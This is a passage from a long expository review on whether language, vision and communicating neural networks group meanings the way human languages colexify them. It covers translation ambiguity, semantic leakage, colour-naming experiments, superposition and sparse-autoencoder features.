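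One prompt in the 2022 study did not contain the ambiguous word. Rassin and colleagues asked for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site". DALL-E 2 drew both the bird and the machine called a crane, but it did not draw both when the prompt only mentioned "a bird and a construction site". The description seems to have led the network to the bird and then to the machine that shares its name. French also uses one word, *grue*, for both. But the network could have learned the link from English captions, or drawn the machine because it resembles a long-necked bird. One prompt is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

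### Ambiguity that appears in translation

Some image generators translate a prompt into English before drawing it, which can make a clear word ambiguous. Russian *svidanie* means a romantic meeting, but its English translation *date* can also mean a fruit or a day on the calendar. Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 meanings that have unambiguous Russian words but share just 17 English translations. The generator Playground 2.5 drew the wrong meaning in 50% of the images.

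This is about what we would expect from the loss of information. If each English word produces pictures of one meaning at a time, on average only 17 of the 37 requests can come out right, whichever meanings the network prefers, and the other 20 (54%) will be wrong. When a language model expanded the Russian prompt before translation, the error rate fell to 22%. The extra words restored some of the context, so much of the original error came from the translation step rather than from the generator confusing the concepts.

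Translation systems make the corresponding error when they choose the wrong translation for an ambiguous word. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, cite research in which conventional systems failed on 40% to 50% of difficult ambiguous cases. In another study they cite, very large language models matched or beat the best translation systems and were right most of the time. These results all predate the current models.

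Errors like these could still be useful evidence if researchers sorted them by how clear the context was. A system that translated *me duele el dedo* as "my finger hurts" after a sentence about taking off a sock would have failed to use the context that separates FINGER from TOE. But the Spanish word *dedo* would still have triggered the error, so it would be stronger evidence of poor use of context than of a tendency to confuse the two concepts.

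### English meanings in other languages

Badanin and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to a real test, because the models misused a word that is not ambiguous in that way in its own language. French *cravate* means a necktie, but one of their models used it for something to pull a horse's saddle with and for the ties around some trees. English *tie* can have all of these meanings.

They started from 100 English words with many meanings and had GPT-4o translate each into nine other languages. Sixteen models then listed five meanings for each translated word, with example sentences. Another model checked the answers against dictionaries. The average share of meanings it rejected ranged from 20% for Apertus 70B to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B.

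These rates exaggerate how often the models would make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the models had to provide five meanings even if the word had fewer. For a word with four dictionary meanings, even a perfect model would have an error rate of 20%. The checking model agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time, but different checking models ranked the 16 models in almost the same order.

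To find where the false meanings came from, Badanin and colleagues took those that Llama models had produced and translated them back into English. About 70% were valid meanings of the English word. The models had apparently given the translation the English word's range of meanings, much as Bislama *harem* has an English form with an Oceanic range of meaning.

The experiment shows that a colexification in one language can cause mistakes in a language that does not have it. These mistakes are the relevant kind of confusion, but they come from English rather than from a tendency shared by many languages. This strengthens the worry that a multilingual network may seem to track colexification when it has only learned the patterns of the languages most common in its training data.

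The same data could help to separate two explanations for the errors. Some pairs of meanings that share an English word also share a word in many other language families, while others share one only in English. If the models carried over both kinds equally often, English alone would explain the errors. If they carried over the widespread pairs more often, something about the concepts would seem to matter too. The comparison would need to account for how common each English meaning is, since models are likely to carry over common meanings most.

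A word can also look the same in two languages and mean different things. German *Angel*, for example, means "fishing rod". Badanin and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models tended to choose the meaning from the language with more training text. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) looks at such "false friends" in models trained on Dutch and English, such as *room*, which means "cream" in Dutch. Bilingual people tend to read false friends more slowly than words that exist in only one of their languages. But when the two languages shared one vector for the spelling, the models had lower surprisal on false friends than on other words, as if false friends were easier.

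One possible reason is that the shared spelling occurs in both languages, so it appeared more often in the model's training data. Whatever the reason, low surprisal does not always mean that a model treats a meaning as appropriate. This also matters for the experiment on colexifiable pairs, whose three groups of words would need to be about equally common in French.

### Concepts that leak into an answer

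An irrelevant concept can also influence a language model's answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, called this *semantic leakage* and found it in 13 models. In their best-known example, a model given that a man likes yellow completes a sentence about his job with "school bus driver".

Semantic leakage sometimes comes from a second meaning of a word in the prompt. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) describes a prompt about a student named Ivory. A model gave the student's favourite colour as white, which fits the material ivory, although the prompt used the word as a name.

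The usual measure of leakage compares two answers from the same model, one with the irrelevant concept in the prompt and one without it. Each comparison scores 1 if the first answer is closer in meaning to the concept, 0 if it is further away and 0.5 if there is no difference. The Leak-Rate is the average of these scores, so chance would produce 50%. The measure records only the direction of each shift, so a Leak-Rate of 70% could come from many tiny shifts or from fewer large ones.

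Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether the leakage came only from inferences about a person's character. They used prompts in which Henry likes koalas and the model has to name Michael's favourite food. The first concept still leaked into the answers of all nine models more than chance would predict, and in four models it leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. Apparently, a concept can influence the answer just by being in the prompt.

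The effect also appeared in questions about gender. When a prompt mentioned that someone had walked past a place or thing stereotypically linked with women, such as a cosmetics store, the share of answers describing the person as female rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. The newest models tested were versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral 7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models may have different rates.

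Leakage is only indirect evidence about whether networks' mistakes fall on colexified pairs, because it occurs between associated concepts, and these don't always share a word. School buses are yellow in the United States, but nobody would expect a language to use one word for YELLOW and SCHOOL BUS. Still, association is one of the best predictors of colexification, so some leaks will fall on colexified pairs for that reason alone.

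Researchers could easily turn the method into a proper test. They could mention one concept in an English prompt and measure how much this raises the probability of another in an unrelated answer, then compare pairs that people associate equally strongly but that languages colexify to very different degrees. More leakage between the widely colexified pairs would be hard to explain by association alone.

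### Do people and vision models miss the same pictures?

Vision models offer another way to compare mistakes, because people can label the same pictures. Two observers may both be right 80% of the time but fail on entirely different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) detects this with *error consistency*, a measure of how often two observers are both right or both wrong, corrected for how often that would happen by chance.

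Suppose a person and a network label 100 pictures. The person is right on 90 and the network on 80. If their mistakes were independent, the expected agreement would be:

chance agreement = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Now suppose they are both right on 76 pictures and both wrong on six. Their observed agreement is 0.82. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the part of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

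κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

A κ of 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. In this example, κ could be at most 0.62, because even if the network missed all ten pictures that the person missed, it would still have made ten other mistakes. Differences in accuracy can therefore make two observers look less alike, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) gives this as part of the reason for low scores in earlier comparisons.

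In the 2020 study, κ between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks agreed with each other more than people did. People were also more accurate than the networks in these experiments, but the best networks have since caught up. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on heavily distorted pictures, and the best models were at least as accurate as the best people.

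*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with people on 960 questions about pictures. Some participants saw a picture for only 80 milliseconds, while others could look for as long as they liked. SigLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, disagreed with people who had only a glimpse 0.87 times as often as expected by chance, a κ of about 0.13. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others at a κ of 0.37 after a glimpse, and 0.63 when they knew the question beforehand and took their time.

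Networks like SigLIP, which process the picture before they receive the question, made mistakes most like those of people who had only a glimpse. Networks that process the picture and question together made mistakes that were, on average, more like those of people who could take their time. Kang and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the networks and the people process pictures in the same way.

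None of these results shows which concepts a network confuses. As *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes, κ is based only on whether each answer was right or wrong. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes the same cat for a boat, this counts as agreement. A comparison with colexification has to use the specific wrong labels that the network gave.

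These four studies of people and vision models don't compare mistakes with colexification data, and their pictures would not be ideal for it. The distorted pictures in *LAION-C*, for example, belong to 16 broad categories, including cats, dogs, boats and chairs. Few of the 120 possible pairs are likely to share a word in many languages. A better set would include fingers and toes, leaves and feathers, and holes and caves, along with pairs that look just as similar but rarely share a word.

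For each pair of concepts, researchers could average the rates at which a network mistakes each one for the other. They could then check whether this average rises with the number of language families that use one word for both. Some pairs look alike to people too, such as a blurred leaf and a blurred feather, so the comparison would also need people's error rates on the same pictures. If the network's mistakes followed colexification only as closely as those human errors predicted, visual resemblance would be enough to explain the link.

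## Do networks divide colours and objects into words as languages do?

The experiments described so far used words from human languages. In other experiments, the networks themselves determine which meanings share a word, which is the closest thing to observing colexification in a network. Most of this work is about colour, because linguists have unusually good data on it. The World Color Survey, for example, recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name the same set of 330 colours.

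Colours shade into one another, so every colour word covers many shades. A language with one word for BLUE and GREEN, such as Vietnamese (*xanh*), has a broader category than English does. Colour naming is therefore a good test of whether networks draw boundaries where languages do, but it reveals little about colexifications like MOON and MONTH, where one word names two clearly different things.

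### Putting numbers on the trade-off

A vocabulary has to balance simplicity against informativeness. The *information bottleneck* account measures both in bits. According to *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), this account can explain how languages represent colours, and the same principle could help machines represent them in a human-like way.

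The account imagines a speaker who sees a colour, forms a slightly blurred impression of it and chooses a word. A listener then tries to work out the colour from the word. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, give the quantity that an ideal vocabulary would make as small as possible:

F = I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

Here M is the speaker's impression, W is the word and U is the actual colour. I is mutual information, the number of bits one variable reveals about another. I(M;W) is the vocabulary's complexity, or how much the words reveal about the speaker's impressions. I(W;U) is its accuracy, or how much they reveal about the colour. β is the weight given to accuracy and is at least 1.

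Suppose that red, orange, green and blue come up equally often. A speaker who sees red thinks there is a 75% chance that it is red and a 25% chance that it is orange, and the reverse for orange. The same goes for green and blue. Identifying one of four equally likely colours takes two bits of information.

If one word covers red and orange and another covers green and blue, hearing a word narrows four possibilities to two, so the accuracy is one bit. If one word instead covers red and green and the other covers orange and blue, hearing the first word leaves a 37.5% chance each of red and green and a 12.5% chance each of orange and blue, so the accuracy is only 0.19 bits. Both vocabularies have a complexity of one bit, because each has two equally common words.

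| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | F if β = 2 | F if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red/orange and green/blue | 1 | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| Red/green and orange/blue | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | −0.89 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 | −9.89 |

Lower values of F are better. When β is 2, the best of these vocabularies is the one with two words that each cover similar colours. Four words are better when β is above about 5.3. Languages with few colour words and languages with many can therefore both be efficient, meaning F is close to its minimum for some value of β. A vocabulary that groups red with green is never the best.

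But very different vocabularies can be equally efficient. If the four colours formed a circle and each was equally easy to confuse with both its neighbours, grouping orange with green and blue with red would be as efficient as grouping red with orange and green with blue.

In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies by choosing a random central colour for each word and having the word mainly cover nearby colours. All of them were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than human languages of similar complexity. Yet 38% did not closely resemble the colour vocabulary of any language in the World Color Survey. The exact share depends on a cut-off that they based on three examples, but efficient colour vocabularies clearly need not resemble human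 ones.

### Networks that make up colour words

Artificial agents have been making up colour words for more than twenty years. In 2005, Steels and Belpaeme's agents developed colour categories from scratch by repeatedly playing naming games, as Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*. Steels and other colleagues did the same with robots in 2009. Adding simple perceptual constraints to later simulations produced more human-like categories.

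In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This balance depended on making the networks communicate with separate symbols, like words, instead of a continuous signal. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that efficient colour naming does not depend on human biology. But the categories did not always resemble human ones, as Carlsson and colleagues point out.

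Carlsson and colleagues got closer to human categories by adding generations. Each generation had two small networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker first learned from 300 examples of how the previous speaker had named colours, starting with random names in the first generation. The two networks then played a game in which the speaker named a colour and the listener tried to pick it out. Their reward depended on how close the listener's choice was:

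reward = exp(−0.001 × d²)

Here d is the distance between the two colours. A choice at a distance of 10 earns 0.90 of the full reward, and one at a distance of 50 earns 0.08.

The final vocabularies were efficient, and they usually resembled human languages more than the random efficient ones did. The result was less clear when the networks only learned from the previous generation or only played the game. This fits the idea that languages have to be both easy to learn and useful for communication.

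This is good evidence that networks can arrive at human-like colour categories without copying them, because these networks had never been exposed to human colour words. But they were given information about human colour perception. Their input was each colour's coordinates in CIELAB, a system designed so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people, and these distances also determined the reward.

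Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, extended this kind of experiment to photographs of everyday objects. They distinguish being useful for a task from being informative in general. For example, if a passenger has only two words to help an inattentive driver go straight, the most useful pair would mean "straight" and "veering", but those words would not tell the driver which way to turn at a junction.

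Tucker and colleagues trained networks to balance usefulness, informativeness and complexity. Informativeness helped the networks communicate about unfamiliar objects, while limiting complexity made their naming more like that of English speakers. The object test compared the networks with only one language, so it does not show whether they group objects as languages around the world tend to.

Communication can also make a network's categories less human. Zhang and colleagues first taught networks to use English colour words as people had used them, then had them play a game in which a speaker had to pick out one of three colours with a single word. They checked whether the categories stayed *convex*, which means that if two shades are both "green", every shade between them is too. Human colour categories are usually close to convex.

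For each word, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest convex region that contained all its colours and measured how much of that region the word covered. The average was 0.60 after the networks had learned from people, but it fell to 0.24 after the speaker had played with a single listener. The pair seemed to have developed private conventions. When the speaker played with 30 listeners in turn, the average was 0.31, almost the same as the 0.32 for people.

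The extra listeners gave the categories a more human-like shape but also moved the words further from their English meanings. The average distance between a word's typical colour for people and for the networks rose from about 40 to 49. The listeners picked the right colour more than 90% of the time in both versions, so successful communication did not guarantee that the categories would have human-like shapes or positions.

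### Naming colours in English

Language models have already learned colour words from people, so the simplest test is to ask them to name colours. Imel and Zaslavsky gave 39 models the 330 colours from the World Color Survey and had them choose a name for each from 14 English words. The researchers described each colour with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. Models that accept pictures also received the colours as images.

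Many models did badly, and some smaller ones produced no coherent categories. Larger models and those with extra training in following instructions did better. Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to the way English speakers divide the colours, but no model matched it exactly. Olmo 2 32B and a Qwen 2.5 model divided the colours more like Mayoruna, one of the languages in the survey, than like English.

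*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) found that typical colours are much easier for models to name than in-between ones. On 111 colours that people name consistently, six models agreed with people 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330 colours, they agreed with two computer models of human colour naming 64% to 83% of the time. The in-between colours matter most here because they show where a model puts the boundaries between words.

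When Gomez-Villa and colleagues let the models name 957 colours freely, 21 terms accounted for about two thirds of the answers. GLM-4.1V called many shades simply "blue", while Qwen 2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". Compounds such as "light blue" are a form of partial colexification.

A model can do well on all these tests by learning how English speakers use colour words, so the results are only indirect evidence about how a network would divide colours by itself.

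### Passing on invented words

To avoid this problem, Imel and Zaslavsky had models learn made-up words such as *tovo* and *feglu*. They copied a 2013 experiment in which people learned invented colour words and passed them on. This process had gradually made random vocabularies resemble those of real languages.

Each chain began with a random assignment of invented words to colours. The model received six times as many examples as there were words in the vocabulary, so a four-word vocabulary had 24 examples. Each example paired a word with three numbers that represented a colour, but the prompt called the numbers "features" and did not mention colour. The model then chose a word for each of the 330 colours, and a random sample of its answers, of the same size, became the examples for the next generation. The chains ran for up to 13 generations, with vocabularies of two to six words, or 14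 to match English.

Imel and Zaslavsky used the four models that had done best in English: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. All four turned random vocabularies into ones that were more efficient and more like human languages. Most of the gain in efficiency came within about four generations, when the chains got close to the theoretical limit. The speed was similar with people.

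Only Gemini produced vocabularies as varied in complexity as those of human languages. The other three usually ended up with vocabularies at the simple end of the human range. With 14 words, they mostly simplified the vocabulary straight away, probably because they could not keep track of the 84 examples. Four smaller models did much worse, ending 19 of their 20 chains with a single word for all colours and the other chain with two.

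Random vocabularies are easy to make more like human languages, so the improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Any learner that gives similar colours the same word will produce compact categories, and human categories are compact too. Imel and Zaslavsky tested this by replacing the language model with a simple program that gives each colour the same word as the most similar example. With 14 words, Gemini's vocabularies were more efficient and more human-like than the program's, but the other three models' were less human-like.

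Imel and Zaslavsky also shifted each final vocabulary around the colour wheel, so that the categories kept their sizes and shapes but covered different hues. This made Gemini's vocabularies less efficient and less like human languages, so the locations of the category boundaries mattered as well as the compactness of the categories.

### Had the models simply read about colour?

The invented words stop a model from repeating what it has read about the word *blue*, but it can still use what it knows about blue things. It could recognise the three numbers as a shade of blue, then give the same invented word to everything it would normally call blue. The result would look human because the model had learned the categories from people.

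Familiarity with the numbers seems to matter. Computers commonly describe colours by their amounts of red, green and blue, so these numbers appear all over the internet. When Imel and Zaslavsky used CIELAB coordinates instead in the English naming task, all four of their best models did worse, and their categories became much less orderly. CIELAB is closer to human perception, so a model that relied only on the distances between the numbers should have done at least as well with it.

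Another experiment used circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, features with no well-known vocabulary. Gemini did poorly when it received each circle as a pair of numbers, but when it received pictures, it developed compact categories over the generations, much as it had with colours. It therefore seems able to form orderly categories for unfamiliar things, though the test was small and had no human vocabularies for comparison.

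Gemini's results are thus compatible with a general tendency to form efficient categories, with knowledge of human colour categories, or with both. Testing it on colours as seen by an animal with different vision could distinguish these explanations. The most efficient boundaries would then differ from the human ones, but a model that relied on its training text would still use the human boundaries.

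The small networks that Carlsson and colleagues trained are far less capable than large language models, but they are stronger evidence on this point because they were not trained on any text. They suggest that learning and communication can produce human-like colour categories from human-like perception alone. It is still unclear whether large language models do the same.

### When people and models share a vocabulary

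*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared people and a language model more directly by having both play the same game. The game used 27 pictures that varied in shape, colour and number of items. Players first learned random names, such as *watopo* and *pikuku*, for 15 of the pictures. They then took turns naming a picture while their partner tried to choose it from a set of four. They could change the names during the game.

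Fifteen pairs consisted of two people, 15 of two copies of Llama 3 70B, and 15 of a person and the model. Over four rounds, the success rate of the human pairs rose from 52% to 80%. The mixed pairs reached about 66%. The model pairs were already successful in the first round but did not improve.

The models gave different pictures the same name more often than people did. When players named all 27 pictures at the end, human pairs used roughly 23 different names (about 84% unique), compared with roughly 17 (62%) for pairs of models. The models' names were also longer. Mixed pairs were closer to human pairs on both measures.

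Sharing a name caused few mistakes in this game. Suppose two of the 15 pictures have the same name, and the three wrong options are chosen at random. When one of the two is the target, the other will be among the wrong options in 3 out of 14 turns, and a guess between them will then be wrong half the time. The shared name therefore causes a mistake in only about 11% of these turns. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this weak pressure to keep names distinct may explain why the models merged so many, but people played under the same pressure and merged fewer.

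In the colour experiment too, most of the models ended up with simpler vocabularies than people did. This could reflect a real tendency to use fewer words, or just how the models produce their answers. In the picture game, for instance, Llama always gave the name to which it assigned the highest probability, which could favour names that were already common.

Many names also shared parts, as words do in partial colexification in real languages. One human pair used *pufepufe* for two green shapes, repeating *pufe* to show that there were two. In all three kinds of pair, communication was more successful when similar pictures had similar names.

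The game directly tests how readily a model lets meanings share a word, but not which meanings it naturally groups. The percentage of unique names does not show whether the pictures that shared a name were the most similar. The model also received each picture as a description that included English colour words like "orange" and "green", so the colours were divided into human categories before the game began.

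### The order of colour words

Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 that languages gain basic colour words in a fairly regular order. Black and white come first, then red, then yellow and green, then blue, then brown, and finally purple, pink, orange and grey. A language with a word for blue should also have one for red, but a language with a word for red may not have one for blue.

Mathewson looked for this order in the translation model NLLB-200, using the 11 colour words in 135 languages. The study averaged each colour's vectors across the languages, then found the direction along which the colours varied most. Their order along this direction was very similar to Berlin and Kay's, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This figure leaves out grey, which can appear at various stages. Placing grey in the middle of the sequence lowers the correlation to 0.86.

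A correlation of 0.93 is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only ten colours it is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.7 to 0.98. A much cruder pattern could also produce a high correlation. If the axis only separated the first five colours in the sequence from the last five, and the order within each half was random, the correlation would still average about 0.77. The network may therefore contain much less of the sequence than a reader would expect from a correlation of 0.93.

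Word frequency could be one reason for such a split. People probably write about black, white and red more often than about purple, pink and orange, and a network's vectors can reflect how often a word appeared in its training text. Mathewson controlled for word length, which is related to frequency because common words tend to be short. This reduced the ordinary correlation across all 11 colours from 0.89 to 0.70. Controlling for frequency itself might reduce it further.

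Even if the order is real, it does not show which colours languages colexify. Black and white are in almost the same place on the main axis, yet they are the first two colours that languages name separately in Berlin and Kay's sequence. The axis also accounts for only 23% of the variation among the colours.

The second axis may be more relevant. It separates red, orange and yellow from green and blue, which is consistent with some languages having one word for GREEN and BLUE. A proper test would check, across all 55 pairs of colours, whether pairs that share a word in more language families have more similar vectors in languages with separate words for the two. It would also need to account for how similar the colours look to people, since that could explain both the shared words and the similar vectors.

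## Do meanings that share a word share features inside a network?

Two concepts can have similar vectors because they share a feature, as FINGER and TOE might share one for "digit", or because superposition makes the directions of separate features overlap. Sharing a feature is like polysemy, while overlap can be more like homonymy because it may be accidental.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

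A vector of two numbers has room for only two perpendicular directions, so it might seem able to hold only two features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more. They trained networks to squeeze a long list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, h is the shorter list, and each column of W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each direction, which estimates how strongly each feature is present. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on important features.

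Suppose there are three features and h has two numbers. The directions can point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. Let each direction have length 1 and each offset be 0. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the network recovers the features exactly.

If the first two features are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network recovers only half of each. If all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers nothing. Researchers call this effect of one feature on another's reading *interference*.

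Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and ignoring the third gives an average squared error of p. When p is 1%, storing all three makes the error about 66 times smaller. When p is 50%, it makes the error slightly larger (0.56 instead of 0.5).

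Longer vectors have much more room for features. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.03 from zero. A network can therefore store far more than 1,024 features with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

### Do related features end up closer together?

The features in that example were independent, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that a network represents correlated features differently depending on how much room it has. With enough room, it gives them perpendicular directions. With less, it places their directions close together, so that each feature strengthens the reading of the other. With even less, it stores only their sum and loses the difference between them, which is the nearest equivalent to having one word for both. Features that are never active together tend to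 point in opposite directions, where ReLU removes the interference.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a similar dependence on space with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia, then trained a small network to compress these records. When the network compressed each record to 200 numbers, words from the same category, such as sports or names, formed clusters. With 800 numbers the clusters were weaker, but they strengthened again when training penalised large weights, as language model training often does.

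Interference can be useful. The network was bad at recovering *Beatles* from a record that contained no other word, but surrounding words improved recovery in 81% of the passages where *Beatles* appeared. The months formed a circle in smaller networks and became almost perpendicular to one another in larger ones, while Roman numerals kept their arrangement up to a larger network size.

So related features end up closer together when the network has little space and further apart when it has plenty. But "related" here only means that the words tend to occur in the same passages. For example, *December* helps the network recover *Christmas*. Finnish links the two through part of a word (*joulukuu*, "December", is literally "Christmas month"), but it would be odd for a language to use the same word for both just because they are often mentioned together.

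Correlations between features also affect whether different networks end up with the same overlaps. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the cosines between features across networks, using sets of ten small networks trained on the same kind of data. The correlation between two networks' cosines averaged just under 0.2 when the features were independent, and was between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the features were correlated.

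*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, between features that rarely occur together, from structural interference, which reflects structure in the data. Incidental overlaps should mostly differ between networks, just as an unrelated language is unlikely to use one word for both the ear on a head and an ear of corn. Researchers could therefore train several networks and count how many have a given overlap, much as linguists count how many language families use one word for a given pair of meanings.

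### Why overlap need not follow shared words

Overlapping features and shared words both cause fewer problems when the two meanings rarely come up in the same context. Sharing a word also works better when the meanings are related, but superposition doesn't depend on that. The table shows what this implies for three kinds of pairs.

| Pair | Do languages use one word? | Do the features overlap when space is tight? |
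|---|---|---|
| LEFT and RIGHT (related, same contexts) | Rarely | Yes, if both are often active at once; otherwise they may point in opposite directions |
| LEAF and FEATHER (related, different contexts) | Often | Perhaps, but no more than an unrelated pair |
| BEARD and TWO (unrelated) | Only by accident | Perhaps, by accident |

With plenty of space, none of these pairs needs to overlap much.

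The entry for LEFT and RIGHT depends on what one vector represents. In the experiment by Prieto and colleagues, it represents a whole passage, which may well contain both words. In a language model, it mainly represents one word in its context, so it seldom has to represent both *left* and *right*. Opposite directions would then cause the least interference, which fits the earlier finding that some models place LEFT and RIGHT at opposite ends of an axis.

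Superposition alone therefore doesn't explain why LEAF and FEATHER would overlap more than BEARD and TWO. If they do, it is probably because they share features, perhaps for being thin and flat or for growing in large numbers. But LEFT and RIGHT should share features too, since they differ in only one respect. Shared features would explain why languages rarely use one word for unrelated meanings, but not why they use different words for opposites.

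### Taking the features apart

To measure this in a language model, researchers first need to find its features. The idea of splitting a word's vector into meaningful parts goes back at least to 2018, when Sanjeev Arora and four colleagues treated the vector of an ambiguous word as a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. The vector for *bat*, for instance, would be roughly a mixture of the vectors for the animal and the club.

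A *sparse autoencoder* applies a similar idea to a model's internal vectors. It is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, give the usual loss function, which training makes as small as possible:

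loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

x is the model's vector and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the non-negative strength of the corresponding feature, and c is a constant vector. The first part of the loss penalises rebuilding errors. The second penalises using many features or strong ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. Minegishi and colleagues usually used 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers.

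The three directions at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock show why the second part helps. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce the same vector as strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The penalty is 2λ for the first set and 5λ for the second, so the loss is lower for the first. That is the right answer if only the first two features were active, each with a strength of 1, whereas the simple network recovered just half of each. In practice, an autoencoder estimates the strengths in one quick step and may miss the best solution.

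The method can also merge features that are separate in the model, so two meanings that share a feature in the dictionary may not share one in the model. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the autoencoder it tests fails to recover features that occur together too often.

### One word with several meanings

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether these dictionaries distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. They used 1,112 pairs of English sentences that share a word. In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, its meaning differs, as when one sentence is about astronauts in outer space. For each pair, they checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences.

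The table shows how often it was, for publicly available autoencoders trained on three models. A perfect dictionary would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

| Model | Same feature when the meaning is the same | Same feature when the meaning differs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

For Gemma and Pythia, the most active feature reveals almost nothing about whether the meaning has changed. The models may still distinguish the meanings, because the most active feature may stand for the word *space* while weaker features show which kind of space it is. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may have little to do with the word's meaning.

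Sometimes the features do distinguish the meanings. In GPT-2 small, the most active feature for *space* in the astronaut sentence favours words like *flight*, *shuttle* and *gravity*. In the sentence about teeth, the most active feature favours words like *layout* and *occupied*.

Autoencoders trained on deeper layers of GPT-2 small more often had different features for different meanings of a word, and the improvement began around the sixth of 12 layers. The same was true of autoencoders trained on the output of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other words. Both results make sense because the surrounding words show which meaning is intended.

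However, an autoencoder that activated features at random would score almost perfectly on this measure, since it would almost never activate the same feature twice. The attention features were also less consistent when the meaning stayed the same, so some of their apparent advantage may come from instability. The deeper autoencoders rebuilt the model's vectors less accurately, which is a reason to be cautious about their scores too.

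Dictionaries can also have a single feature for quite different uses of a word. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature for *too* that covers both "it was too hot" and "me too", and another that responds to cookies both in recipes and on websites. When training also penalised features that could be split into others, the dictionary had a separate feature for each meaning of *too*. The earlier merger was therefore at least partly due to the autoencoder.

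All these tests use ambiguous English words, so they are only indirect evidence about colexification. They show that meanings with the same spelling can share a feature, but not whether meanings with different English words, such as FINGER and TOE, also do. They also don't separate related meanings from accidental homonyms.

The sentence pairs could still provide a quick first test. Researchers could take the pairs where the word's meaning differs and check whether the two meanings share a feature more often if many other language families also colexify them. Both sentences in a pair use the same word, so shared spelling alone could not explain a difference between pairs. The main difficulty would be matching enough of the meanings to concepts in CLICS.

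### Neurons shared between categories

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how much broader categories share *neurons*. They call each number in a vector a neuron, and they count each autoencoder feature as one too. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 neurons with the highest average activity in Gemma 2 2B. They then divided the number of neurons on all four lists by the number on at least one.

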